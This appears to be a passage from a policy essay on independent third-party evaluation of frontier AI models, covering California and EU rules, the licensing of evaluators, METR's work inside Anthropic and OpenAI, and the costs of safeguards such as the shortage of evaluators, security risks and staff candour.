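California's SB 53 protects neither influence nor independence. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators took part, but they can comply without hiring any. The EU's code of practice goes further, because companies that sign it agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception makes sense given the shortage of evaluators,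 but it gives companies little reason to help end that shortage.

An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, took the licensing approach. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. Such a law gives companies good reason to seek a certificate, and just as much reason to choose the most lenient approved body. Forest companies faced the same choice among certifiers, and Isman found that they would pay thousands of dollars more for a lenient one. The state would therefore have to inspect the certifiers as well as approve them.

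Under a duty without licensing, a company can comply by hiring a friendly firm that knows little about AI. India's 2025 rules on environmental audits suggest how a legislature could combine a duty with licensing, by making audits compulsory and mostly preventing companies from choosing their auditors. The state would need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluator, but not its own experts in every kind of AI risk.

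### What the safeguards cost

Every rule that excludes an assessor shrinks a pool that is already very small. The six people METR placed at Anthropic are equal to more than a fifth of METR's technical staff, and METR has now agreed to work inside OpenAI as well. The industry's two most prominent arrangements therefore rely on the same nonprofit. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, both companies may benefit. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has begun talks with several other organisations. New evaluators will take time to become good. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

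The shortage of evaluators is a reason to phase in strict rules. A government could begin by requiring disclosure of past advice, then bar advisers from assessing their own clients once each company has two or three other groups to choose from. The shortage is a weaker reason to accept bad terms on publication, since letting evaluators speak freely doesn't require more of them.

Access also creates security risks. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a thief who wants a company's secrets may find it easier to attack a nonprofit with a few dozen staff than the company itself. Anthropic had METR staff work on company laptops in its own offices, which reduces this danger but also gives the company control over the machines the evaluators use.

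Compulsory access could make people inside the company less candid. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. In interviews like these, a researcher who expects a regulator to read the notes may say less. Engineers may stop writing down half-formed worries. Compulsion doesn't always have this effect, since managers confided in Braithwaite's inspectors even though the inspectors had legal powers.

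The law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to hand over test results, monitoring logs and training records, while keeping interviews voluntary and confidential. The records exist whether or not employees are willing to talk, and evaluators would use interviews mainly to learn which records to request. If an engineer mentioned a week when the monitoring was off, the evaluator could publish what the logs show without quoting the engineer.
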